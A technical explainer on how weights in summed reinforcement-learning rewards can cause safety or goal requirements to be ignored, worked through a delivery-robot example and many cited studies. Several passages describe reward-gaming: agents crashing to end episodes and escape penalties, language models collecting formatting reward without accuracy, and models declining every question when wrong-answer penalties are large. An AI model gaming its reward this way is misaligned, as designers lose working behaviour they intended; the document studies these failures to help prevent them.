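# How to weight safety and goal requirements in a summed reward so that none is ignored

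## Several requirements, one reward: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. A human designer writes the rule that produces the reward. Designers usually want more than one thing. For example, a delivery robot should bring the parcel and also avoid running into anyone. Since the standard algorithms work with a single number per step, designers usually score each requirement separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. However, a requirement can have a positive weight in this sum and still have no effect on what the agent learns to do.

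### Policies, episodes and returns

At every time step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, where it stands and who is nearby), takes an action, collects a reward and ends up in a new state, usually with some chance involved. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. An episode is one run from start to finish, say one delivery. Comparing policies takes a total for the whole run, and *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard one, the return:

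return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all chance events.

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end, but it also reduces the weight of late rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. A cautious policy therefore scores lower for being slow, even if speed is not one of the requirements. When every episode is sure to end, the designer can avoid this by setting γ = 1.

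### Safety requirements and goal requirements

A safety requirement is that something must never happen, and a goal requirement is that something must happen at least once. Temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions on how a run unfolds, can express both. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) uses the operators "globally" (G) for what holds at every step and "finally" (F) for what holds at some step. "Never on the wet floor" is then G(not wet), and "reach the depot" is F(depot). A single violation breaks a safety requirement for good. An agent can often keep a perfect safety record by doing nothing, so safety terms alone rarely produce a useful machine.

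The natural measure of a policy on one such requirement is the probability that a run satisfies it, called the satisfaction rate when measured over many episodes. Most designers want not only good separate rates but also the conjunction, with all requirements holding in the same episode. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) write such demands in SPECTRL, a small task language from earlier work, with phrases of the form "achieve this, ensuring that". In their main example, an agent in a nine-room building must visit corner rooms in a given order while avoiding an obstacle, and training aims to maximize the probability that the whole specification holds. A run that touches the obstacle before arriving fails, as does a run that never arrives.

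*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that discounted rewards cannot always represent the probability of satisfying a requirement, even when the only requirement is to reach a goal. The proof compares a direct policy, which heads straight for the goal, with a patient policy, which enters a side state. If the direct policy always arrives and the side state has no exit, any correct reward must score the direct policy higher by some margin. The environment is then changed slightly, so that the direct policy has a small chance of getting stuck forever and the side state has a tiny chance, at each step, of leading to the goal. The patient policy is now the better one, because it is certain to arrive eventually. But it takes so long that discounting shrinks the value of its arrival to almost nothing, and the direct policy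 still scores higher under the same reward.

So if the designer has to fix a discounted reward before knowing the environment's transition probabilities, no choice guarantees that the highest-scoring policy is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. Alur and colleagues note that the same argument applies to safety requirements. They also show that the designer can avoid the problem for both goal and safety requirements by replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward and letting the reward depend on a small memory of earlier events in the run.

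### The summed reward

With n requirements and one term rᵢ for each, the summed reward at each step is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where wᵢ is the weight of requirement i. The return of an episode adds up R over time, and because both operations are plain addition, their order does not matter. One can total each term over the episode first and apply the weights afterwards. Averaging over chance events preserves sums too, even when the terms are correlated. Writing Vᵢ for the expected return of term i alone, this gives

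V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

*gTLO* (2022) states the same property and points out that non-linear ways of combining the terms generally lack it. The equation implies that, for a given set of weights, the n separate averages completely determine the ranking of policies. A weighted sum therefore gives the same score whether the failures fall in the same episodes or in different ones, a difference that would matter for a conjunction.

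A separate score for each requirement is not enough to rank all policies. One policy may reach the depot more often while another stays drier, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) observes that such scores give only a partial ordering until someone supplies a rule for trading one against another. The weighted sum is the simplest rule. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that one can always rewrite a problem with a weighted sum as an ordinary problem with one reward. The drawback is that the learning algorithm then works only on the total and not on the separate requirements.

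The survey also defines a weight as the amount that one unit of a requirement's score contributes to the total. In its example of a mine with several minerals, the scores are kilos of each mineral and the weights are prices per kilo. Weights therefore act as exchange rates, and only their ratios affect which policy is best. Weights of 10, 5 and 1 favour the same policy as 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625.

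Designers often treat weights as grades of importance. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), a framework for training agents with verified properties, suggests setting them by hand according to importance or preference, with higher weights for properties that are more likely to hold. Neither rule accounts for how much a requirement's score can change or how much that change would lower the scores of other requirements.

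*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a recent example of hand-set weights. It pairs each logical formula with a number. For Island Navigation, a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal tile without stepping into water, the numbers are 100 for never being in the water, 50 for reaching the goal and −1 as a time penalty. The system also has a safety veto, which a plain weighted sum lacks. Once a run violates any safety formula, the system stops adding up the terms and gives a fixed reward of zero or less until the run ends.

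### A delivery robot with four policies

In an invented example, a delivery robot must reach the depot, stay off a wet floor and keep its distance from people. Each requirement has its own reward term, which gives 1 at the end of an episode if the requirement held and 0 if it did not. Without discounting, the expected return of each term equals the probability that its requirement is satisfied. The expected total is then a weighted sum of these probabilities, which is the objective that Hammond and colleagues use. The weights are 10 for the depot, 5 for the wet floor and 1 for distance. The robot can follow one of four policies.

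| Policy | Reaches depot | Stays off wet floor | Keeps distance | Score (weights 10, 5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short route | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 14.26 |
| B: long route | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 15.21 |
| C: long route, driven slowly | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 15.04 |
| D: standing still | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |

B has the highest weighted sum, so the robot should learn B if training works as it should. B is not the best policy in any column, though. A reaches the depot more often, and D is the best on both safety requirements. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Optimization Via Vector Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the general point that the policy with the best weighted sum need not be best for any individual objective.

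Now delete one term at a time and see which policy wins.

| Policy | All three terms | Without depot term | Without wet-floor term | Without distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.26 | 4.46 | **10.76** | 13.30 |
| B | **15.21** | 5.91 | 10.26 | **14.25** |
| C | 15.04 | 5.94 | 10.09 | 14.05 |
| D | 6.00 | **6.00** | 1.00 | 5.00 |

If the depot term is removed, the robot stands still, and if the wet-floor term is removed, it takes the short route through the puddle. Removing the distance term doesn't change what the robot does, even though the term has a positive weight. A requirement is called dropped if the designer could delete its term from the reward without changing the learned behaviour, as with the distance requirement here.

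Comparing B with C shows why. Driving slowly raises the distance score by 0.03, which is worth 0.03 at a weight of 1, but lowers the depot score by 0.02, which is worth 0.20 at a weight of 10. B would still be ahead if the distance weight were tripled. The break-even weight is the weight at which the gain and the loss are equal.

### Met, traded off, dropped

Suppose the designer had hoped for a rate of 0.95 on the depot requirement and 0.99 on each safety requirement. Under B, the robot meets the wet-floor requirement but falls short on the depot, at 0.93, and on distance, at 0.96. These shortfalls look alike in a table of satisfaction rates, but they have different causes. The depot term is the only thing that keeps the robot moving, but the robot gives up some deliveries because the long, dry route earns more reward in total. To recover those deliveries, the designer has to raise the depot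 weight from 10 to above 29, and the robot then takes the short route across the wet floor. The distance term has no effect, since the long route gives the same distance rate with or without it.

A requirement can be met even when its term has been dropped, because "met" describes the outcome and "dropped" describes the term's influence. If the long route happened to run through an empty corridor, B might keep its distance in 99 per cent of episodes without any distance term, but only until people started using the corridor. Even at 0.96, the distance term looks fine in a training log because it reaches 96 per cent of its maximum.

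Dropping a requirement is not always a mistake. If the designer holds that one point of delivery rate is worth ten points of distance-keeping, B is the right policy. The complaint is fair if the designer chose the weight of 1 to mean "least important of three things that must all hold". The policy to look for is then the one most likely to meet all three requirements. If the three events are independent, that policy is C, which meets them all with probability 0.91 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.892, against 0.884 for B. This small difference depends on independence. From the rates alone, B's probability could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.93. The policies differ more in how often they come too close to people in the corridor, which B does in 4 episodes out of 100 and C in 1.

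Experiments with trained agents show the same sensitivity to weights. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a simulated point had to reach a target without touching obstacles. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for a collision. The summed objective gave decent results only when the penalty was 1 and did poorly when it was 0.1. Training produced more correct runs when a collision also ended the episode, presumably because the agent then lost its chance to reach the target.

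An earlier driving study, *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), varied the collision penalty between −1 and −5 and the penalty per action between −0.05 and 0. Some of the resulting policies were safer and others quicker, which is an ordinary trade-off. The collision rate alone can't show whether a weak collision penalty still changes the route or has no effect. Finding out requires training again without the collision penalty.

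## How a requirement comes to be dropped

The delivery robot ignored its distance term because the term's weight was too small to make slow driving the best policy. But a robot can also keep driving fast even when slow driving is the best policy, because training never reaches that policy. The two robots behave identically, so the designer can't tell from behaviour alone whether to change the weight or the training.

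*Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, distinguishes an optimizer too weak for its reward from a reward that omits something the designer wanted. The paper's first reward covered correctness, thoroughness and brevity but not timing. Training improved everything the reward covered but made timing worse, so the remedy was to add a term for timing, not to strengthen the optimizer. Giving a requirement too small a weight has much the same effect as leaving it out.

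### The break-even weight

Keep the depot weight at 10 and the wet-floor weight at 5, and write w for the distance weight. The long route at normal speed (B) and the same route driven slowly (C) then score

B = 14.25 + 0.96w

C = 14.05 + 0.99w

C wins when 0.03w is greater than 0.20, which means w > 6.67. In general,

break-even weight = weighted loss on all other terms ÷ gain on the requirement

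The formula does not include the requirement's importance. If slow driving raised the distance score by only 0.003, the weight would have to exceed 66.7, however much the designer cared about the people in the corridor. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports this inverse relation in an experiment with an agent that had to explore while avoiding holes. When the researchers made each hole count for less, they needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results.

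The loss in the formula also includes terms that the training algorithm adds by itself. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting randomly, to keep the agent exploring. The size of this bonus is set by a coefficient called the temperature. Using an agent that must stay away from a cliff, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that the bonus outweighs any fixed penalty if the temperature is high enough. A penalty that worked in one training run can therefore fail in another that has the same reward but a higher temperature.

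In *Acrobotics*, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) tested what small reward terms do in practice by training a simulated four-legged robot to cross an obstacle course, then retraining it with one term removed at a time. The completion rate was at least 87 per cent in all four runs with the full reward. It was still 89 per cent without the penalty on torque variation (abrupt changes in the turning force at the joints). Without the penalty on abrupt changes of action, which had a coefficient a million times larger, it fell to 0.2 per cent.

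Gagné-Labelle and colleagues suggest the tiny coefficient as a possible explanation, but there may be others. The two penalties discourage similar movements, so the larger may have been enough on its own. Coefficients on quantities with different units are also hard to compare. Removing a penalty on joint acceleration, whose coefficient was only 2.5 times that of torque variation, also left the completion rate within the normal range. But the robot then used more torque than in any normal result (16,677 on the paper's measure, where the range ended at 15,990), so this term did change the behaviour despite its tiny coefficient. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues claim in the text that torque variation had a similar effect, but the value in their table, 14,996, is within the normal range.

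### The window of usable weights

Raising the distance weight w far beyond 6.67 eventually causes a different failure. Standing still (D) scores 5 + w, which exceeds C's score when 0.01w > 9.05, or w > 905.

| Distance weight | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 6.67 | B: long route |
| Between 6.67 and 905 | C: long route, driven slowly |
| Above 905 | D: standing still |

The upper limit exists because even the slow robot comes too close to someone in 1 episode out of 100, and a parked robot never does. Both limits depend on the other weights. If the designer halves the depot weight, they become 3.33 and 450. Without a depot term, the robot stands still at every distance weight. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. When they trained language-model agents on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero for every random seed (the number that fixes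 the chance events of a training run).

There may also be no distance weight that makes C the best policy if slow driving improves the distance score very little. For example, if it raised the score only from 0.96 to 0.9605, C would need a distance weight above 400 to beat B, but standing still would already beat B at a weight of about 231.

A language model that may decline to answer has no reason to answer if the penalty for wrong answers is too large, and the limit is easy to calculate. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model is right with probability q, the expected reward for answering is q − λ(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones maximizes its reward by declining everything,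 unless it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. A designer who wants answers from a weaker model has to start with a smaller penalty.

In experiments, the range of workable weights tends to be narrower than this arithmetic suggests. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), only 2 of 49 pairs of penalty weights produced an agent that met both requirements and still did its task well. *TherapyGym* (2026) tried safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 on a therapy chatbot. Removing the penalty raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43. The two largest penalties often pushed the total reward below zero early on and made training unstable, so 0.1 was the only usable value of the four.

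*BSO* (2026), a method for training language models to be both helpful and harmless, also works well only within a range of safety penalties. A small penalty barely reduced harmful answers, and a penalty of 30 worked best. At 40 and above, harmlessness got worse, although a larger penalty should, if anything, have improved it.

An overly large weight can work worse than no weight. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), several agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. Over 30 training runs of each version, the agents took an average of 106 steps with a large penalty for failing, 28 with no penalty, and 18 with a multiplier, which is a weight that training itself adjusts. The large penalty was meant to make the agents finish, but it delayed them. The best policy for that reward can't explain the delay, so the problem must lie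 in the learning.

### When the weight is right and the learner misses the policy

Suppose the designer gives all three of the robot's terms a weight of 1. The break-even weight for distance is now 0.02 ÷ 0.03 = 0.67 and the upper limit is 90, so 1 is a usable weight. C is the best policy, but it beats B by only 2.89 to 2.88, and the robot has to detect this difference in episodes whose rewards vary by much more.

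For a term that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). If the three outcomes are independent, their variances add up:

B: 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.1134

C: 0.91 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.1017

After N episodes on each route, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.2151/N). The true difference of 0.01 equals two standard errors when N is 4 × 0.2151 ÷ 0.01², or about 8,600 episodes per route. After only 100 episodes per route, the comparison would point to the wrong route about four times in ten.

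The figure of 8,600 episodes shows how weak the signal is just above the break-even weight. It isn't a forecast of training time, because learning algorithms usually adjust individual actions and don't compare finished routes. Tripling the distance weight to 3 increases C's lead to 0.07, and about 490 episodes per route are then enough. No weight brings the number below about 215, because telling 0.96 from 0.99 takes that many even when only distance counts. A weight well inside the window is therefore a better choice than one barely above break-even.

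More data per update also helps. When Gagné-Labelle and colleagues halved the number of robots they simulated in parallel from 1,024 to 512, the completion rate fell to 0.4 per cent. They attribute this to a noisier reward signal.

To find out whether the weight or the training caused the problem, the designer can obtain the slow policy another way, such as by programming it or training with a much higher distance weight. The designer then scores both policies with the original weights over enough episodes. If the slow policy scores higher than the one the robot learned, training failed to find it. If it scores lower, the distance weight is too small.

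Raising one requirement's weight while leaving the others alone cannot lower the best policy's score on that requirement. Let P be the best policy at the old weight and Q the best at the new one. Q's total reward was no higher than P's before the change and is no lower after it, so the change added at least as much to Q's total as to P's. The amount added to each total is the increase in weight times that policy's score on the requirement, so Q's score on the requirement is at least as high as P's.

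*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which a requirement was met less well after its weight was raised. The researchers trained language models to produce diagrams of business processes and gave 60 per cent of the reward weight to correct syntax. The Llama model's syntax score fell to 0.662, from 0.926 under the reward without special weights. The paper attributes this to a collapse into a narrow set of outputs, most of which broke the syntax rules. Assuming that the other terms kept their relative weights, a learner that found the best policy could not have scored lower on syntax after the change, so raising the weight further would be the wrong repair. Results for a second model, Qwen, were more mixed.

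A term can also influence the learner without improving the result. *LocusRL* (2026) tested this on language models playing competitive games, using a reward that scored individual moves by fixed rules. Reversing the sign of this reward badly damaged play for all three seeds, but training with the proper sign did no better than training on wins and losses alone. The reversal showed that the term reached the learner, whereas deleting it would have suggested otherwise.

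### Violations that are too rare to learn from

An agent learns from differences in reward between the things it tries. Many methods for training language models sample a group of answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference is called the advantage. If a reward term gives every answer in the group the same score, it contributes nothing to the advantages.

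*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) shows that when a reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the expected squared size of the resulting update is at most proportional to p(1 − p). This bound is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for rewards in general, the useful part of the update is at most proportional to the square root of the reward's variance.

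At the robot's distance rate of 0.96, p(1 − p) is less than a sixth of its maximum. If training compared groups of eight episodes, 72 per cent of the groups would contain no violation. Safety requirements are especially prone to this, since a reasonable agent meets them most of the time even before training has taught it to.

Some violations are common enough for a model to learn from them. Li and Shi trained a small language model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks solved by typing commands into a computer, and penalized destructive commands. Over five seeds, the penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 10 per cent with the penalty and 12 per cent without it, a difference well within the noise. This is good evidence that the penalty affected what the model learned, but weaker evidence that a capable agent would keep its success rate, because this model rarely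 solved the tasks in either case.

The safe behaviour also has to appear in the samples, because no reward can strengthen an action the agent never takes. Li and Shi add a reward for the compliant action and start training with a few scripted demonstrations. In their tests, the penalty without these additions did not produce agents that were reliably both successful and compliant.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example in which no safety weight can prevent the unsafe action. The agent learns inside a model of its environment and chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and an unsafe one with reward 1 and a safety cost of 1. The model's training data contain no unsafe events, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent takes the unsafe action, a violation occurs in the real environment, and a multiplier raises the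 safety weight. But the weight multiplies a predicted cost of 0, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action however high the weight gets.

The designer can detect this problem by counting how often violations and the safe alternative appear in each batch of training data. If either count is close to zero, the remedy is to change the data, for example by starting more of the delivery robot's episodes in a crowded corridor or showing it some slow drives.

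### Late penalties and inaccurate value estimates

Because of discounting, a requirement needs a larger weight if its term arrives later than the reward it competes with. Suppose the robot is rewarded for fast driving at once, but the distance term arrives 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even weight rises from 6.67 to about 18. Between these two weights, discounting makes the fast policy optimal, so even a perfect learner would drop the requirement. To check whether discounting is the cause, the designer can score the fast and slow policies with and without it. Discounting is the cause if the slow policy scores higher only without it.

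A discount factor closer to 1 helps, as does applying the penalty when the violation occurs. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) estimates violations separately from rewards, so that distant but unavoidable violations count fully in the agent's decisions.

Sometimes the only safety signal is a single verdict at the end of an episode, such as that a monitor stopped it. The agent then has to work out which of its many actions caused the stop. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) converts such verdicts into estimated costs for each step. *TraCeS* (2025) learns similar estimates from episodes labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Both methods help only if the labelled episodes include violations.

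Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that predicts the return the agent can expect. With equal weights, C's return is higher than B's by about a third of one per cent. A critic that is wrong by one per cent can easily rank the two routes in the wrong order, and may keep doing so if the error is systematic.

*FlowDPG* (2026) shows how much a robot can depend on these differences. A robot arm had to open a case, handle the pods inside, close the case and put it down. The full reward included a term for progress within each stage and a bonus for completing a stage. The robot completed 80 per cent of the stages without the progress term and 76 per cent without the stage bonus. With neither, it completed 60 per cent, less than before reinforcement learning. A closed case looks much the same before and after the pods are handled, and the remaining reward didn't distinguish the two situations.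 The robot often skipped the pods and put the case straight down. The paper concludes that the critic's signal then carried "more noise than information".

The designer can find such errors by comparing the critic's predictions with the returns the agent actually gets, ideally with a separate critic for each requirement. If the errors are larger than the gain, the critic needs more data or a reward that marks the difference earlier and more clearly.

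### Clipped rewards and early endings

Training code often limits the reward to a fixed range to keep updates stable. If it clips each step's reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 50 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a reward that deducts points for each fault in a piece of work, up to a ceiling. Once the deduction reaches the ceiling, further faults don't lower the reward, so repairing just one of many faults doesn't raise it. Recording the reward before and after clipping reveals the problem. Dividing all the weights by the same number fixes it if the sum then stays within the range, since only the weights' ratios matter.

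Rescaling can also leave one term with little influence. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found that when training added two rewards before normalizing, one reward's effect on a language model's updates was 10 to 20 times weaker than the other's.

Penalties can also lead an agent to end the episode early. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 for every step near people and needs 120 steps to get through a crowded corridor. It would lose 12 to collect a depot reward of 10. If hitting a wall ends the episode without a penalty, the robot does better by hitting the wall. Roy and colleagues warn of this effect and of its opposite, in which an agent delays the end to collect more bonuses.

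This may be what happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a robot arm had to reach a target between pillars. In early runs a collision ended the episode, and without an extra reward term that signaled nearby pillars, the arm ended up colliding in every episode. The researchers then let episodes continue after a collision. They didn't test what caused the collisions, but their reward penalizes the arm at every step for its distance from the target and for the time it takes, and a collision would have ended both penalties. The agent in the 2021 reach-avoid experiment, which did better when collisions ended the episode, had no such per-step penalties to avoid.

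*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a method that ends episodes with some probability when a robot violates a constraint, which in effect multiplies the reward by the probability that the episode continues. If a step has a task reward of 1 and penalties of 3, its total is −2. A violation that ends the episode with probability 0.9 changes this to −0.2, so the robot gets a higher reward by violating the constraint. The paper avoids this by making every reward term zero or positive, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high power use.

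Positive reward terms can also lead an agent to ignore a requirement. In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026), an agent adjusted a box around an object in an image and was supposed to stop when the box fitted. It earned about 0.42 per step, or 6.3 over the maximum of 15 steps, but could earn at most about 6.0 for stopping. It never learned to stop until the researchers replaced a penalty that had discouraged it from slowing down, so the difference in reward may not be the whole explanation.

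Such behaviour usually shows up in the episode lengths and the reasons episodes end. A drop in violations is little evidence of safer behaviour if episodes are also getting shorter and fewer of them reach the goal.

### An easier requirement learned first

A summed reward gives points for each requirement separately, and some requirements are much easier to meet than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language-model agents, describes models that get the points for correct formatting while their accuracy stays flat.

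*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes training a language model to solve problems while reasoning in a particular language. At first, the researchers added the reward for using the language to the reward for solving the problem. Nearly all the wrong answers that still received some reward came to use the right language, and these wrong answers received between 44 and 82 per cent of the total reward. The paper's remedy is a conditioned reward, which gives credit for the language only if the model also solves the problem.

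*JudgePanel* (2026) changes the weights during training. Once nearly every answer meets the easy requirement, its term no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but with fixed weights it keeps its share of the total. The method gives more weight to requirements that are far from their target and less to those that have reached it.

A model that learns the easy requirement first can still catch up on the harder one. *SAW* (2026) compared three ways of weighting format and correctness while training a small language model to use software tools. The format score levelled off at different times, but all three versions ended with similar scores on both requirements. A designer who sees the format score rise faster should therefore let training continue at first. If correctness is still flat long after the format score has levelled off, waiting longer is unlikely to help, and a conditioned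 reward or a change of weights is worth trying.

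## Choosing weights that give requirements equal priority

A designer who decides that reaching the depot, staying off the wet floor and keeping a distance from people matter equally still has to choose what to make equal: the coefficients in the sum, the range over which each weighted term can vary, each term's influence on the learning update, or how far each requirement falls short of its target. For the delivery robot, these choices give different weights and, in one case, a different policy. The table sets the depot weight to 1, since only the ratios between the weights matter.

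| What is equal | Weights (depot : wet floor : distance) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1 : 1 : 1 | C |
| Ranges | 1 : 3.3 : 24.5 | C |
| Influence on the update, measured while the robot follows B | 1 : 2.6 : 1.3 | C |
| Largest shortfall from target | no fixed weights | B |

The last row uses the targets from the first section, 0.95 for the depot and 0.99 for each safety requirement. B's largest shortfall is 0.03 (on distance) and C's is 0.04 (on the depot), so B is narrowly the best. C scores highest under all three sets of weights, but a robot could easily find C with one set and miss it with another.

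### Equal coefficients and the failure-rate bound

The best argument for equal coefficients applies to pass-or-fail terms like the robot's. An episode fails the conjunction if at least one requirement fails. Adding up the separate failure rates counts every such episode at least once, so

chance of meeting all requirements ≥ 1 − (sum of the separate failure rates)

For C, this gives a bound of 1 − (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.89. The bound is 0.88 for B, 0.64 for A and 0 for standing still. These bounds hold whether or not the failures are independent, whereas the earlier figure of 0.892 for C relied on independence.

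With n requirements, each given a weight of 1, the expected total is n minus the sum of the failure rates. The policy with the highest expected total therefore also has the highest guaranteed minimum chance of meeting every requirement. Weights of 10, 5 and 1 lack this property, and B had the highest total under them.

A policy with a higher guarantee doesn't always have a higher true probability of meeting every requirement. B could still meet all three in up to 93 per cent of episodes, which C can't do. But the winner under equal coefficients fails at most n times as often as the best policy available, where n is the number of requirements and failing means missing at least one of them. This is because any policy fails at least as often as it misses its worst requirement, and with three requirements the worst one accounts for at least a third of the summed failure rates. No policy in the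 example has a sum below 0.11, so every policy fails in at least 3.7 per cent of episodes, while C fails in at most 11 per cent.

The bound becomes useless when there are many requirements with moderate failure rates. For ten requirements that each hold in 90 per cent of episodes, the guarantee is 0. The argument also fails if a term penalises every step of a violation, because the total then measures how long violations last rather than how many episodes contain one.

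Equal weights express equal preference only if the rewards have similar scales, as Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues note in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020). Their example is a robot rewarded for the floor area it cleans and penalized for energy use in kilowatt-hours and force in newtons. With the weights unchanged, measuring energy in watt-hours would multiply the energy penalty by 1,000.

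Even with pass-or-fail terms, equal coefficients can leave a tie. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) describes a car that must reach a green zone within seven steps, avoid a blocked area and stay in its lane, but can't do all three. One path crosses the blocked area and the other leaves the lane, so each meets two requirements, and someone has to decide which violation is worse.

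For the delivery robot, the practical objection is the weak signal described in the previous section. Detecting C's lead over B takes about 8,600 episodes per route.

### Equal influence on the update

A designer can strengthen a weak term by dividing each requirement's advantage by its standard deviation before summing. Every requirement then has a similar average influence on the policy, whatever its units. *PackFlow* (2026), a method for predicting how molecules pack into crystals, does this with one reward based on energy and another based on forces. Combining the raw rewards would have required hand-tuned scale factors to keep one from dominating. *MO-GRPO* (2025) likewise normalizes several rewards within each group of sampled answers.

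The drawback of normalizing each objective separately is that the weights then depend on the agent's current behavior. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that this normalization replaces the chosen weight wᵢ with one proportional to wᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the objective's current spread. It preserves the chosen weights only if all objectives with a positive weight have the same spread. If the largest spread is κ times the smallest, a weight can be up to κ times too large or too small.

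Each of the robot's pass-or-fail terms has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so a requirement gets more weight as violations become rarer. The wet-floor weight is 0.31 times the depot weight when the robot takes the short route (A) and 2.6 times when it takes the long route (B). The wet-floor requirement therefore gets the least weight when the robot violates it most often, which is the opposite of what most designers would want.

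Normalizing only once, after summing the weighted terms, avoids this because it scales every term by the same number and keeps their ratios the same. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) takes this approach, centring each component's advantage and then dividing them all by the standard deviation of the sum.

Rownak and colleagues chose to normalize after the sum, which preserves the weights but, they acknowledge, lets terms with a large spread dominate the update. In their experiment on the engine and battery of a hybrid truck, they had already divided each of the six cost terms by a fixed reference value, so the weights were meaningful and worth preserving. If the units are arbitrary, the weights mean little, so it makes sense to fix the scales before training and then normalize only the sum.

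### Equal shortfall from a target

A designer who wants all requirements to hold may care most about whichever is furthest from its target. Minimizing the largest shortfall prevents the agent from offsetting a neglected requirement with excellent results on others. Once a requirement reaches its target, improving it further earns no extra reward.

The result still depends on how the shortfalls are scaled. B has the smallest maximum shortfall in satisfaction rates, but dividing each shortfall by the requirement's range puts C ahead of B. B's 0.03 on distance becomes 0.75, because the distance score varies by only 0.04 between policies, while C's 0.04 on the depot remains about 0.04. The targets also have to be attainable, because a requirement with an unattainable target can have the largest shortfall throughout training and take up most of the training effort.

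No fixed weights reproduce this rule in general, because the requirement that needs attention changes as the agent learns. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each return to between 0 and 1 and measures its weighted shortfall from an ideal value slightly above 1. A smoothing parameter moves the objective between the largest shortfall and the ordinary weighted sum. *Focal Reward* (2026) keeps a weighted sum and the same total weight, but adjusts the individual weights according to how nearly the agent satisfies each criterion. Multipliers also move weight towards unmet requirements.

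### Weights from ranges

Dividing each term by its range removes the units and keeps the weights fixed during training. For each requirement, moving from the worst to the best attainable score is then worth one point. The following procedure applies this to the robot.

1. **Put the requirements on one scale.** Pass or fail, counted once per episode, is the simplest choice. If violations are too rare or too abrupt to learn from, a graded score carries more information. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, make the penalty proportional to the distance between the violating state and the region where the property holds. Robustness also gives credit for a safety margin, so the designer should cap the positive side. Otherwise a very wide berth around people could pay for a drive through the puddle.

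2. **Find the best and worst attainable scores.** Train once on each requirement alone and add a baseline, such as standing still. Training on the depot alone gives A, and training on either safety requirement gives D. Together these runs show that the depot score varies from 0 to 0.98, the wet-floor score from 0.70 to 1 and the distance score from 0.96 to 1. The ranges are 0.98, 0.30 and 0.04.

3. **Set each weight to 1 divided by the range.** This gives 1.02, 3.33 and 25. The designer can also subtract the worst score once per episode, which makes the totals easier to read. Subtracting it at every step would bring back the problems with episode length described earlier.

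4. **Check the break-even weights.** With the depot at 1.02 and the wet floor at 3.33, slow driving pays once the distance weight exceeds 0.68, and standing still wins above about 90. A weight of 25 is well inside this window.

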